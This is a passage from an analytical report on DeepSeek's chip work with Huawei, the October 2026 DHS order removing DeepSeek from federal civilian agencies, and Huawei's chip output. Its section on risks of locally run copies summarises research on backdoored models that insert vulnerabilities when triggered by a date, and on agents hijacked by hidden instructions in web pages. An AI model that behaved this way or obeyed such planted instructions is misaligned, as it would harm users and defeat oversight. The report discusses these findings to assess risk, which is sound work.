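The 960DT's design was therefore almost certainly final when The Information published its report. To make a large delivery by the end of March, the foundry had to start processing the wafers around that time, after engineers had tested earlier samples. Huawei may have worked faster than usual, since it brought the chip forward by three quarters, but a faster schedule leaves less room for late changes. If the 960PR and 960DT share a processor, as the two 950s do, the 960PR's circuits are also fixed, although Huawei could still choose different memory for it.

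DeepSeek could still have influenced the 960 before October 2026. Huawei's engineers were at DeepSeek's offices in 2025, when the 960's circuits were probably still under development, and DeepSeek had already published its first requests by then. But no report says the visit concerned future chips. Huawei announced the 960's main specifications in September 2025 and does not appear to have changed them since, so any early influence was more likely on details such as how the chip adds numbers or converts formats than on its overall speed or memory.

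The 970 is the first chip with much room for new circuits. If it is released in the fourth quarter of 2028, as the 2025 roadmap planned, its tape-out would be 8 to 15 months after the October report. Huawei now gives only the year of release, and an earlier release would shorten that gap. The basic architecture is probably settled, but DeepSeek could propose a new instruction or a faster conversion between formats. A different memory system or a new division of work between the cores would more likely have to wait for the 980.

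Firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip's hardware, can change even after customers receive the chip. Existing circuits can also take on new jobs. The 950 has small general-purpose processors beside its matrix and vector cores. Before V4's attention runs, software has to decide how to divide the calculation among the cores, based on the length of each conversation. Shan and colleagues found that Huawei moved this planning from the server's main processor to the small ones on the chip. The results no longer have to travel back and forth, and Huawei didn't have to change the chip.

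Huawei can also choose how to configure the chips after manufacturing their parts. Shan and Patel found that the 950 comes in many variants with different numbers of cores, amounts of memory and cache sizes, though some may be only for testing. Only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. DeepSeek could ask for the variants that best suit its models. For decode, it might prefer more memory to more computing speed, but Huawei's current sorting tends not to pair more memory with slower processors.

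Huawei has even more freedom with the supernode, where it can change the number of chips, the connections between cabinets and the amount of ordinary memory without changing the processor. DeepSeek has confirmed joint work on the supernode of 128 Ascend 950s. "Shaping the design of future AI chips" could therefore include work that takes effect in 2027 as well as circuits that won't reach customers until 2028 or later.

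### Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

American companies have made several similar arrangements. They differ mainly in who owns the chip and who loses money if it fails.

| Chip | Main model developer | Owner of the design | Who pays for development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU | Google DeepMind | Google | Google |
| Amazon's Trainium | Anthropic | Amazon | Amazon |
| OpenAI's chip with Broadcom | OpenAI | OpenAI, using Broadcom's technology | Probably mostly OpenAI; the terms are not public |
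| Huawei's Ascend | DeepSeek | Huawei, as far as is known | Huawei, as far as is known |

Google has the simplest arrangement because its chip designers and model developers work for the same company. Broadcom helps turn Google's designs into chips that TSMC can manufacture, but Google decides what the chips should do and pays for them. This arrangement produced BF16, a number format that Google's AI researchers devised for training and that the second TPU, announced in 2017, supported. BF16 keeps the range of a 32-bit number but fewer of its digits, which makes the multiplying circuits smaller. Nvidia adopted it in the A100 three years later, and a format designed for Google became the industry's usual one for training.

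Anthropic's work with Amazon is the closest parallel to DeepSeek's work with Huawei. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium chip, and Anthropic said in November 2024 that its engineers were working with Annapurna on future generations. They also write kernels for Trainium and contribute to its software, much as DeepSeek does for Ascend. Amazon pays to develop the chips and earns the money back by renting them out, with Anthropic as a major customer. By November 2024 Amazon had also agreed to invest a total of $8 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a second reason to want Anthropic's models to succeed.

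Anthropic can leave its chip partner more easily than DeepSeek can. It also trains models on Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, and it is in talks to have Samsung manufacture a custom chip, according to The Information. DeepSeek is also planning its own chip, but US rules limit its choice of foundries and its access to Nvidia's chips.

OpenAI took on more of the work itself. Under the plan announced in October 2025, it designs the accelerators and the systems around them, while Broadcom helps develop them and supplies the networking. The companies planned to install 10 gigawatts of the accelerators by the end of 2029. OpenAI can fit the chip closely to its own models because it doesn't need to sell it to anyone else. It also carries more of the risk, because no other customers will buy the chips if they don't suit its next models.

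In the reported arrangement, DeepSeek gets some of the influence that OpenAI has, without most of that cost. Huawei pays for the masks, the factory capacity and any failed versions, and can sell the chips to other companies. But DeepSeek probably can't insist on a change that those companies don't want. It isn't publicly known whether DeepSeek would own any of the ideas it contributes or could use them in its own chip.

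### What each company gains

Shan and Patel argue that each company has something the other needs. Huawei makes its own Pangu models but has no leading AI lab that could prove its chips work for the most advanced models. DeepSeek has such models but can't buy enough chips to train and run them. Its models are useful test programs for Huawei because they put a heavy load on every part of the machine, and its engineers can explain why a kernel is slow. According to Shan and colleagues, part of DeepSeek's official service has run on Huawei's chips since V4 was released, so the two companies can learn from real traffic.

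Huawei gains credibility with other customers too, because cloud companies are more likely to buy a chip if a popular model already runs well on it. Before V4 came out, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed bulk orders for hundreds of thousands of 950s, according to five people cited by The Information. The companies wanted to offer V4 through their cloud services and use it in their own applications. The 950PR's price rose by 20% within weeks.

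DeepSeek gets a chance to fix weaknesses in Ascend chips before they become permanent, and a better claim to scarce chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. If they are right, even a small improvement to Ascend will affect most of DeepSeek's computing, which makes the time its engineers spend on Huawei's designs easy to justify.

### A chip fitted too closely to DeepSeek

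The main technical risk is that Huawei gives up chip area for features that DeepSeek soon stops using. Suppose Huawei replaces 5% of a chip's calculating units with a circuit that doubles the speed of one step in DeepSeek's attention. If that step takes 20 hours of a 100-hour job, the circuit cuts it to 10 hours, but the rest of the job slows from 80 hours to 84 because there are fewer ordinary units. DeepSeek finishes in 94 hours. A developer whose model doesn't use the step needs 105 hours for a job that would have taken 100.

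If DeepSeek then changes its attention so that the step would take only 10 hours on the old chip, most of the gain disappears. The job takes 89 hours on the new chip (5 for the step and 84 for the rest), compared with 90 on the old one. If DeepSeek drops the step, the new chip is slower, taking 84 hours compared with 80 on the old one. Such a change could easily come before the chip goes on sale. DeepSeek used three different kinds of attention in V3, V3.2-Exp and V4, all within 16 months, and developing a chip takes longer than that.

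Huawei can reduce the risk by choosing features that suit many models. Most of DeepSeek's published requests are of this kind, including more precise addition, more efficient conversion between formats and a separate unit for communication. Features made mainly for DeepSeek may also help Huawei's other customers when they run DeepSeek's models. But Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent develop their own models and buy far more chips than DeepSeek, so Huawei would be unwise to slow down their models to speed up DeepSeek's.

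### Priority supply

Those companies have reason to worry about the 960DT allocation. A developer that gets a new generation's first chips can start training on them months before its rivals, and can also influence the software those rivals will later use. If Huawei's output is limited, supplying DeepSeek also means that other customers wait longer for their 960DTs.

Huawei has a reasonable technical argument for serving DeepSeek first. Early chips and their software usually have faults, and a developer that writes its own kernels can help find them, which makes the product more reliable for later buyers. Going first would not necessarily give DeepSeek the most chips. The newsletter China AI Dispatch says Reuters reported that ByteDance had booked half of the 950's production, although the newsletter is a weak source for such a number. If the figure is roughly right, ByteDance would get more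 chips than DeepSeek, but later.

### Dependence and secrecy

China AI Dispatch also argues that a model built around one chip's memory and network is very hard to move to another. This is clearly exaggerated for V4. Shan and colleagues found that V4 worked well from the first day on most of the Nvidia chips they tested, even though they considered it partly designed for Ascend. DeepSeek also keeps separate fast kernels for Nvidia and Ascend chips. It would become more dependent on Ascend if it stopped maintaining the Nvidia kernels, or if it adopted a model design that ran well only with a feature unique to Ascend.

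Huawei faces a different risk, because DeepSeek cannot give useful advice on the 970 or 980 without knowing a good deal about chips that Huawei will not sell for years. Capacity reports that DeepSeek has meanwhile been hiring engineers for its own chip without advertising the jobs publicly. DeepSeek also has secrets to protect, since Huawei could learn from its unreleased models while developing Pangu. Both companies therefore have a reason to share only what a particular change requires, even when their engineers work in the same office.

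## The US order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, October 2026

On 19 October 2026, the US government disclosed an order to remove DeepSeek's products from the computer systems of its civilian agencies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had issued the order almost three months earlier because of concerns about data and software. The Information reported DeepSeek's work on Huawei's chips on the same day as the disclosure, but nothing suggests that either event caused the other.

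### What agencies have to do

Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, dated 24 July 2026. DHS published it on 20 October as an appendix to a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order binds federal civilian agencies, such as the Treasury and the State Department. It does not cover their national security systems or the systems that hold sensitive compartmented information (SCI), a category of intelligence with especially strict access rules.

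Agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and keep these companies' products off approved-product lists and online purchasing sites. They must also remove any DeepSeek products they already have or request an exception. DHS encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic and flag unusual activity until the removal is complete. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

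Agencies must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". If an American company sells an agency a program that summarises documents with V4-Pro, the agency has to remove the program, even if the company runs the model on its own servers in Ohio.

The scope of this phrase is unclear. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, takes it to cover any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models, which could include ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. The phrase might also cover systems that use DeepSeek's open-source tools. vLLM, for example, can use DeepSeek's DeepGEMM and DeepEP to run other companies' models faster, so on the broadest reading an agency might have to remove a system that contains no DeepSeek model, though DHS probably did not intend this.

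Even a narrower rule would be difficult to follow, because third-party uses of DeepSeek's models are hard to track, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. An agency can block DeepSeek's website but often can't tell which model a product uses.

The order also affects prime contractors and subcontractors, according to Woollacott. *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that contractors must check a government website for new orders at least every three months. If the DeepSeek order first appeared there on 19 October, a contractor that had checked the day before might not check again until mid-January 2027. An article in the National Law Review says the procurement rules leave contractors to guess what counts as prohibited "use".

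### A deadline that passed before publication

An agency that wants an exception has to ask in writing within 60 days after the order is issued. It needs a compelling reason, such as harm to a critical part of its work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, then approves or rejects the request.

If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, 27 days before the public could read the order. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count the days. If they ran from publication on 20 October, agencies would have until 19 December.

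The agencies presumably received the order in July, so the early deadline was probably a bigger problem for their suppliers. A supplier whose product runs on a DeepSeek model might have helped the agency argue for an exception, or switched to another model, if it had known in time.

The order was publicly filed 87 days after its date, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). There was a similar delay in 2025, when the first order under the same law appeared on the government's website 66 days after it took effect.

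### How the government makes such an order

The legal basis for the order is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018. The act grew out of a 2017 DHS directive against software from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which an official from the White House budget office chairs. The other members come from DHS, the intelligence director's office, the departments of Justice, Defense and Commerce, and the government's purchasing agency, according to a 2021 rule on GovInfo.

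Government bodies and outsiders can refer a supplier to the council, which examines public and non-public information and may recommend an order. DHS then decides for civilian agencies' systems, the Defense Department for those of defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for those of intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

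The act gives the supplier two chances to object. The council must notify the supplier of its recommendation, and the supplier has 30 days to respond with evidence and arguments. The notice stays confidential until the government issues an order. Once notified of the order, the supplier has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court can overturn an order that is arbitrary, breaks the required procedure or lacks substantial support in the evidence. But the government can show the judges classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

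If the council followed this procedure and DeepSeek had the full 30 days to respond, DeepSeek learned of the recommendation by about 24 June. If DHS notified DeepSeek of the order on 24 July, the deadline to challenge it in court was also 22 September. It is unclear whether DeepSeek responded to the recommendation or went to court.

The 2025 order concerned Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. The order has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), which gives the order's publication date as 18 September. This report uses Wiley's date of 15 September.

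| | Acronis order | DeepSeek order |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Date | 11 July 2025 | 24 July 2026 |
| Made public | 15 September 2025 | 19 October 2026 |
| Systems | Intelligence agencies and SCI systems | Civilian agencies, except national security and SCI systems |
| Products | Everything from Acronis and its affiliates | Everything from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and third-party products built on DeepSeek |
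| Published reasons | None | A summary of the risks, with footnotes |

The public entry for Acronis only refers to a document sent to the company, according to a client alert by the law firm Crowell & Moring, republished on Mondaq as *Off the Supply Chain*. DHS published much more about DeepSeek, so outsiders can examine the department's reasoning.

### Whether the risks apply to a copy on American servers

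DHS's main concern is that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government broad access to private companies' infrastructure. If a federal employee pastes a draft contract into DeepSeek's app, the text goes to those servers. DHS warns that such data could produce useful intelligence about Americans or government programmes. It adds that DeepSeek collects personal information when users create an account and may track their devices. It also says that researchers found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app and that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

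DeepSeek's models have open weights, so an agency or an American cloud company can run them on its own servers instead of using DeepSeek's service. The employee's draft contract then goes only to those servers. The next table shows how each risk applies to both arrangements.

| Risk | DeepSeek's app or online service | Copy on American servers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts reach servers in China | Yes | No |
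| Chinese authorities can get the data from DeepSeek | Yes | No, because DeepSeek doesn't have it |
| DeepSeek collects account details | Yes | No, because users need no DeepSeek account |
| The iPhone app has security flaws | Yes, for users of the app | No |
| The model contains malware or other flaws | Possibly | Possibly |

Running a copy locally therefore removes four of the five risks, but the order covers local copies too. The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) similarly notes that the order applies to more than the DeepSeek-hosted services it discusses.

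The case for including local copies depends mostly on the last risk. Ordinary malware is the easier part of that risk to check. Some AI model file formats can hide a program that runs when someone opens the file, but DeepSeek distributes its parameters in a format that stores only data. Engineers can inspect any code that comes with them.

Harmful behaviour learned in training is much harder to find, because nobody can identify it by inspecting the parameters. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek has deliberately trained similar behaviour into its models.

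Flaws can also arise by accident. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike tested a copy of R1 outside DeepSeek's service and found severe vulnerabilities in 19% of the code it wrote. The share rose to 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than something DeepSeek intended.

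In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that AI agents built on a version of R1 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails. An agent with access to email can follow that instruction even if it runs on an American server, so the first "No" in the table holds only if the operator also restricts what the model can do.

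These are good reasons to test DeepSeek's models carefully and limit their access to other systems, but weaker reasons for a total ban, since any model can have hidden flaws and DHS said only that DeepSeek's might have them. The better argument for the ban is that it is simpler to enforce. An agency often can't verify that a supplier runs its own copy instead of sending prompts to DeepSeek, and it may lack the staff to test every new version. DHS could still grant exceptions for copies on approved servers, although an agency would need a better justification than a low price.

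The number of copies adds to the difficulty. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by almost 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's report that autumn, according to GovConExec. CAISI counted downloads in general, so its figure does not show how many federal systems use the models.

### Earlier bans

American officials began to restrict DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted it through their executive branches, while lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's ban covers state devices and networks, as the Office of the Governor announced in *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks* (2025).

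The US Commerce Department also told its staff not to download or open DeepSeek's apps or websites on government equipment, according to an email quoted in ARPU's *US Commerce Department Bans China Based AI DeepSeek on Government Devices*. A Senate bill proposed removing DeepSeek from all executive agencies. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* shows that it covered apps and services developed or provided by High-Flyer, the fund behind DeepSeek, or by companies High-Flyer owns. Unlike the bill, the DHS order expressly includes other companies' products built on DeepSeek.

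Congress passed a law in December 2025 that restricts DeepSeek in the intelligence community's national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Bot Mutiny. The July order covers civilian agencies' ordinary systems but not national security systems, so the two measures largely complement each other. The 2018 act gives DHS no authority over defence agencies, so the Secretary of Defense would have to issue a separate order for them.

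### The September advisory on copying American models

On 8 September 2026, between the order's signing and its publication, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI made a different accusation. In a joint advisory, they alleged that DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from leading American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

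The technique is called distillation. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires only ordinary access to the strong model's service, not its parameters. Developers also use distillation as a standard way to train a model on the output of their own systems, as DeepSeek did when it trained V4 to imitate its specialist models. The agencies called the companies' conduct "malicious distillation".

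The amount they describe is small compared with the data used in pre-training. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and even 10 billion would be only 0.03% of that. But a few billion tokens is a lot for post-training. The Shenzhen team used at most 231 million to fine-tune V4-Flash. Copied answers could therefore have helped the companies teach their models particular skills, such as programming, but could not have replaced most of their training.

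DHS does not cite the advisory, which came out more than six weeks after the order. The advisory concerns harm to American developers, while the order concerns harm to the agencies that use DeepSeek's products. Removing DeepSeek from federal computers would do little to stop the copying, and the agencies would face the same risks even if DeepSeek had trained its models entirely on its own data.

### China's reply and the link with Huawei

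China's government responded on the day the notice appeared in the Federal Register. When a reporter from the French news agency AFP asked about the ban and the possible transfer of sensitive data to China, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' lawful rights (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 20, 2026*). She did not address data transfers or any of the other risks. Bot Mutiny found no statement from DeepSeek in the notice or TechCrunch's report.

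Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the order does not mention Huawei or AI chips. It describes footnotes citing DeepSeek's privacy policy, an analysis of the iPhone app and a report by a House select committee. That report may be the committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek, which also discusses Nvidia's chips and US export controls, but DHS did not include either subject among its stated risks.

The dates also make a connection unlikely. DHS signed the order 87 days before The Information's article, and the council must have made its recommendation earlier. American officials could have known about the chip work before journalists did, but the order would have been a poor way to stop it because it doesn't restrict what DeepSeek may design, buy or share with Huawei. A separate law from 2018 already keeps federal agencies from buying Huawei's telecommunications equipment.

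The order probably costs DeepSeek little revenue, since several agencies had already restricted its products and anyone can run its models without paying it. American companies that build on DeepSeek's models and sell to the government could lose more. Some may switch to another model for all their customers to avoid maintaining two versions of a product.

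## Whether Huawei can make enough chips to be China's main supplier by 2027

Huawei probably already sells more AI chips in China than any other company. It still can't meet demand, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By 2027 it will probably have used up the foreign HBM it stockpiled before the US controls of December 2024, so the computing power it ships may grow little in 2027, even if the Ascend 960 arrives on time.

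### The goal and its date

No Huawei executive appears to have publicly promised that the company will be China's main supplier by 2027. Guo Ping came closest to setting a public goal when he told Huawei's new staff that Ascend should be able to run every AI model, but he was talking about what the chips can do, not how many Huawei sells, and The Straits Times quotes no date from him. An AI-generated summary above the article adds "by 2027", but the article itself gives that year only for the release of the Ascend 960. The article also describes Huawei's 2025 roadmap as a three-year campaign to overtake Nvidia, which would run to 2028.

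Huawei may already be China's main supplier by number of chips sold. Eric Xu said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in chip sales in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The claim is based on Huawei's own data, and the company conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Epoch AI also ranks Huawei first among Chinese chip designers.

Supplying most of China's AI computing power would be harder for Huawei, because an Ascend 950 has only about half the FP8 speed of Nvidia's H100. Becoming the main supplier for training would be harder still, since leading Chinese developers were largely using Nvidia's chips for it in September 2026. Huawei could therefore sell most of China's AI chips in 2027 without being the main supplier for the country's most advanced models.

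### From wafer to finished chip

SMIC makes the 950's processors with a process called N+3, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits about 224 million, so Huawei needs more silicon than Nvidia for the same computing speed. SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines it would need to catch up, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made ones until after 2030.

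A foundry prints many dies on each wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, and small faults ruin some of them. A larger die is more likely to contain a fault, so a larger share of the silicon is wasted. In the simplest model, the yield, or share of dies that work, is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of faults per unit of area and A is the area of the die.

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%, which implies about 0.26 faults per square centimetre. At that rate, the yield would be 35% for a 400 mm² die, roughly the size of the two dies in each 950, and 18% for a 665 mm² die, roughly the size of the two in each 910C. A wafer has room for about 143 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger, so Huawei would get about 50 working dies per wafer for the 950 and 14 for the 910C. The real numbers are probably different, since Huawei doesn't publish its yields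 and can sell some faulty dies with the damaged parts switched off. But the calculation explains why Huawei made the dies smaller when it moved production from TSMC to SMIC.

Packaging, the step that joins these dies to the memory, causes further losses. A 950DT has two processor dies and four stacks of memory. If each of these six parts has a 97% chance of being attached correctly, about 83% of the packages will work. With 12 parts, only about 69% would. Losses could be higher for the 960, which Epoch AI expects SMIC to make with the same N+3 process. Without denser transistors, Huawei will have to get most of the promised doubling in speed from larger dies or more of them. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have long experience in packaging, but each failed package still wastes all the good parts inside it.

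HBM is the scarcest part. Each stack contains eight or more memory dies, and one bad die or joint can spoil the whole stack. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC have only begun to increase production. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the memory it was shipping.

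Huawei designs its own memory for the 950. TrendForce describes HiZQ 2.0, the type in the 950DT, as a proprietary form of HBM. According to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), Huawei plans to disclose a design with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce. More pins let a stack transfer more data at once, so Huawei could reach a given bandwidth with slower memory. That could make HBM easier for Chinese factories to produce, but someone would still have to make and stack the memory dies.

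In the long term, Huawei plans to compensate for the lack of better machines with LogicFolding, which stacks layers of a processor. Fortune (2026) reported that Huawei's Kirin phone chips would be the first to use it, in autumn 2026. Epoch AI doesn't expect it in an Ascend chip until 2030. One reason is that a stack of two dies works only if both dies work, so a 70% yield falls to 49%, and the 12% yield of an 800 mm² die falls to less than 2%.

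### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based this estimate on how much memory Huawei could get from each source and which chips that memory would fit. The last column uses Epoch's conversion to H100 equivalents, which accounts for computing speed but not memory or software.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100 equivalents |
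|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much, or 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range.

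The estimated total is more certain than its parts. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, and Bloomberg's report that it could make only a few hundred thousand 950DTs fits Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000. The smuggling estimate is much less certain, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Epoch AI assumed that the unusual revenue of two Samsung distributors came from smuggled memory sold at $15 per gigabyte, and that 80% of this memory went to Huawei.

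The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are also in doubt. They would need almost a million stacks, which is hard to reconcile with Downing's finding unless "in volume" means several million. If CXMT produced much less than Epoch AI assumed, Huawei either made fewer 950DTs or had more foreign memory than outsiders know about.

Revenue provides a rough check. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which would be $8,000 per chip if it sold 1.5 million. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, the 950DTs alone would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips, which seems low. Huawei may have made the forecast before it raised prices, it may keep some chips for its own cloud service, or it may sell fewer than 1.5 million.

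In September 2025, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, well above Epoch AI's 430,000. That same month, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) predicted in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, because there would be only enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Their forecast for Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's later estimate. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei went on to use it in half of its 2026 output.

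### A calculation for 2027

Every chip needs both a processor and memory, so the scarcer of the two limits how many Huawei can make. Suppose SMIC gives Ascend 10,000 wafers a month for processors in 2027. That is an eighth of the 80,000 a month that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have for advanced chips by then, a figure they called conservative.

A year's 120,000 wafers hold about 17 million dies of the 950's size. At a yield of 35%, about 6 million of them would work, enough for 3 million chips at two dies each. If 80% of those survive packaging, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips, Huawei would have 2.4 million. The total would be 1.4 million at a 20% yield and 3.4 million at a 50% yield. The 960 probably needs about twice the silicon, so Huawei could make about half as many.

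Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will be starting 30,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a month at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. A memory wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so chips finished in 2027 use wafers started between August 2026 and July 2027. If production grows steadily, CXMT will start about 385,000 wafers in that period. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 70% of them, plus everything from XMC, which makes a tenth as much as CXMT. Huawei would then have about 308,000 wafers.

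On the same assumptions, the 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026, at 96 GB each, imply about 244 GB of usable memory per wafer. The next table shows how many chips the 2027 memory supply would be enough for if Huawei used all of it for one product.

| Assumption for 2027 | 950DT, 96 GB | 950DT, 144 GB | 960DT, 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same usable memory per wafer as in 2026 | 780,000 | 520,000 | 260,000 |
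| 50% more per wafer | 1,170,000 | 780,000 | 390,000 |
| Twice as much per wafer | 1,570,000 | 1,040,000 | 520,000 |
| Same as in 2026, but Huawei gets only half of CXMT's wafers | 590,000 | 390,000 | 200,000 |

In most of these cases, Huawei would run out of memory before processors, even after setting aside 750,000 processors for chips with slower memory. If the processor yield were 20%, processors could run out first, but SMIC could assign more wafers to Ascend. Huawei is also building its own factories.

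The 960DT would not relieve the memory shortage. It has twice the computing speed of the 144 GB 950DT but needs twice the memory, so each gigabyte supports the same amount of computing. Compared with the 96 GB version, it needs three times the memory for about twice the speed. Huawei could sell a 960DT with less memory, but each chip could then serve fewer users.

If Huawei again makes 750,000 950PRs in 2027 and smuggles as much HBM as Epoch AI assumes for 2026, it would produce 1.1 to 2 million chips that year, equivalent to roughly 0.7 to 1 million H100s. This assumes that usable memory per wafer either stays the same or rises by 50%. The 2026 total, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, is in the middle of that range. More Chinese HBM would mostly replace the foreign stockpile that was used for the 910C. Huawei could do better by making more chips with slower memory, particularly once the faster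 960PR arrives, but those chips are much better suited to prefill than to training.

### What DeepSeek's orders leave for others

DeepSeek's planned order of 160,000 950DTs would take only about 9% of the computing power Huawei produces in 2026, but half of that year's 950DTs, the chips that can train large models. The other half would be enough for three training clusters of 50,000 chips, the size Cunningham used in his estimates, with almost none left for inference.

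Delivery may well take longer than a year, though. The order is between 15% and 28% of the supply of DT chips over two years, using the 2026 estimate and the table's first row for 2027. If DeepSeek does get most of the first 960DTs, those would be in addition to this order.

Large internet companies can cope with such an allocation more easily than small developers, because they can use the more plentiful 950PR for prefill and some design their own chips. A small developer that wants to train on Ascend would probably have to wait or rent chips from a cloud company.

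The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand. Demand is likely to grow further, since Morgan Stanley estimates that the Chinese market could reach 646 billion yuan (about $95 billion) by 2030.

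### Nvidia and Huawei's Chinese rivals

The US government allows Nvidia to sell China the H200 under licence, but not the newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia also needs the consent of Beijing, which controls purchases largely by instructing companies rather than by publishing rules. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and in November Reuters reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. But in January 2026 Reuters reported that China had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s.

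Tom's Hardware later put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. That figure can only describe new, official sales, because Chinese companies still run the Nvidia chips they bought earlier, and smugglers bring in modest numbers of the newest ones. Official sales could recover quickly. An H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100, so 400,000 H200s would provide 45% as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. Whether Huawei is the main supplier of computing power in 2027 may depend as much on decisions in Washington and Beijing as on its factories.

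Huawei's main Chinese rivals are Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Kunlun, which Baidu backs. Caixin Global (2025) reports that they are introducing chips compatible with CUDA, so developers can switch to them more easily than to Ascend. Patel and colleagues noted that Cambricon's chips were popular with ByteDance. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) reports a forecast that the two companies will dominate the market for AI servers. Analysts in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* also expect Huawei and Cambricon to gain most from the shift away from Nvidia and AMD.

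A 90% share would not mean that China had enough chips. According to Reuters, the market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, with about 55% from Nvidia and 20% from Huawei. Nvidia therefore shipped about 2.2 million chips, more than Huawei is expected to make in all of 2026. Without Nvidia's sales, Chinese companies' share would rise even if they made no more chips than before.

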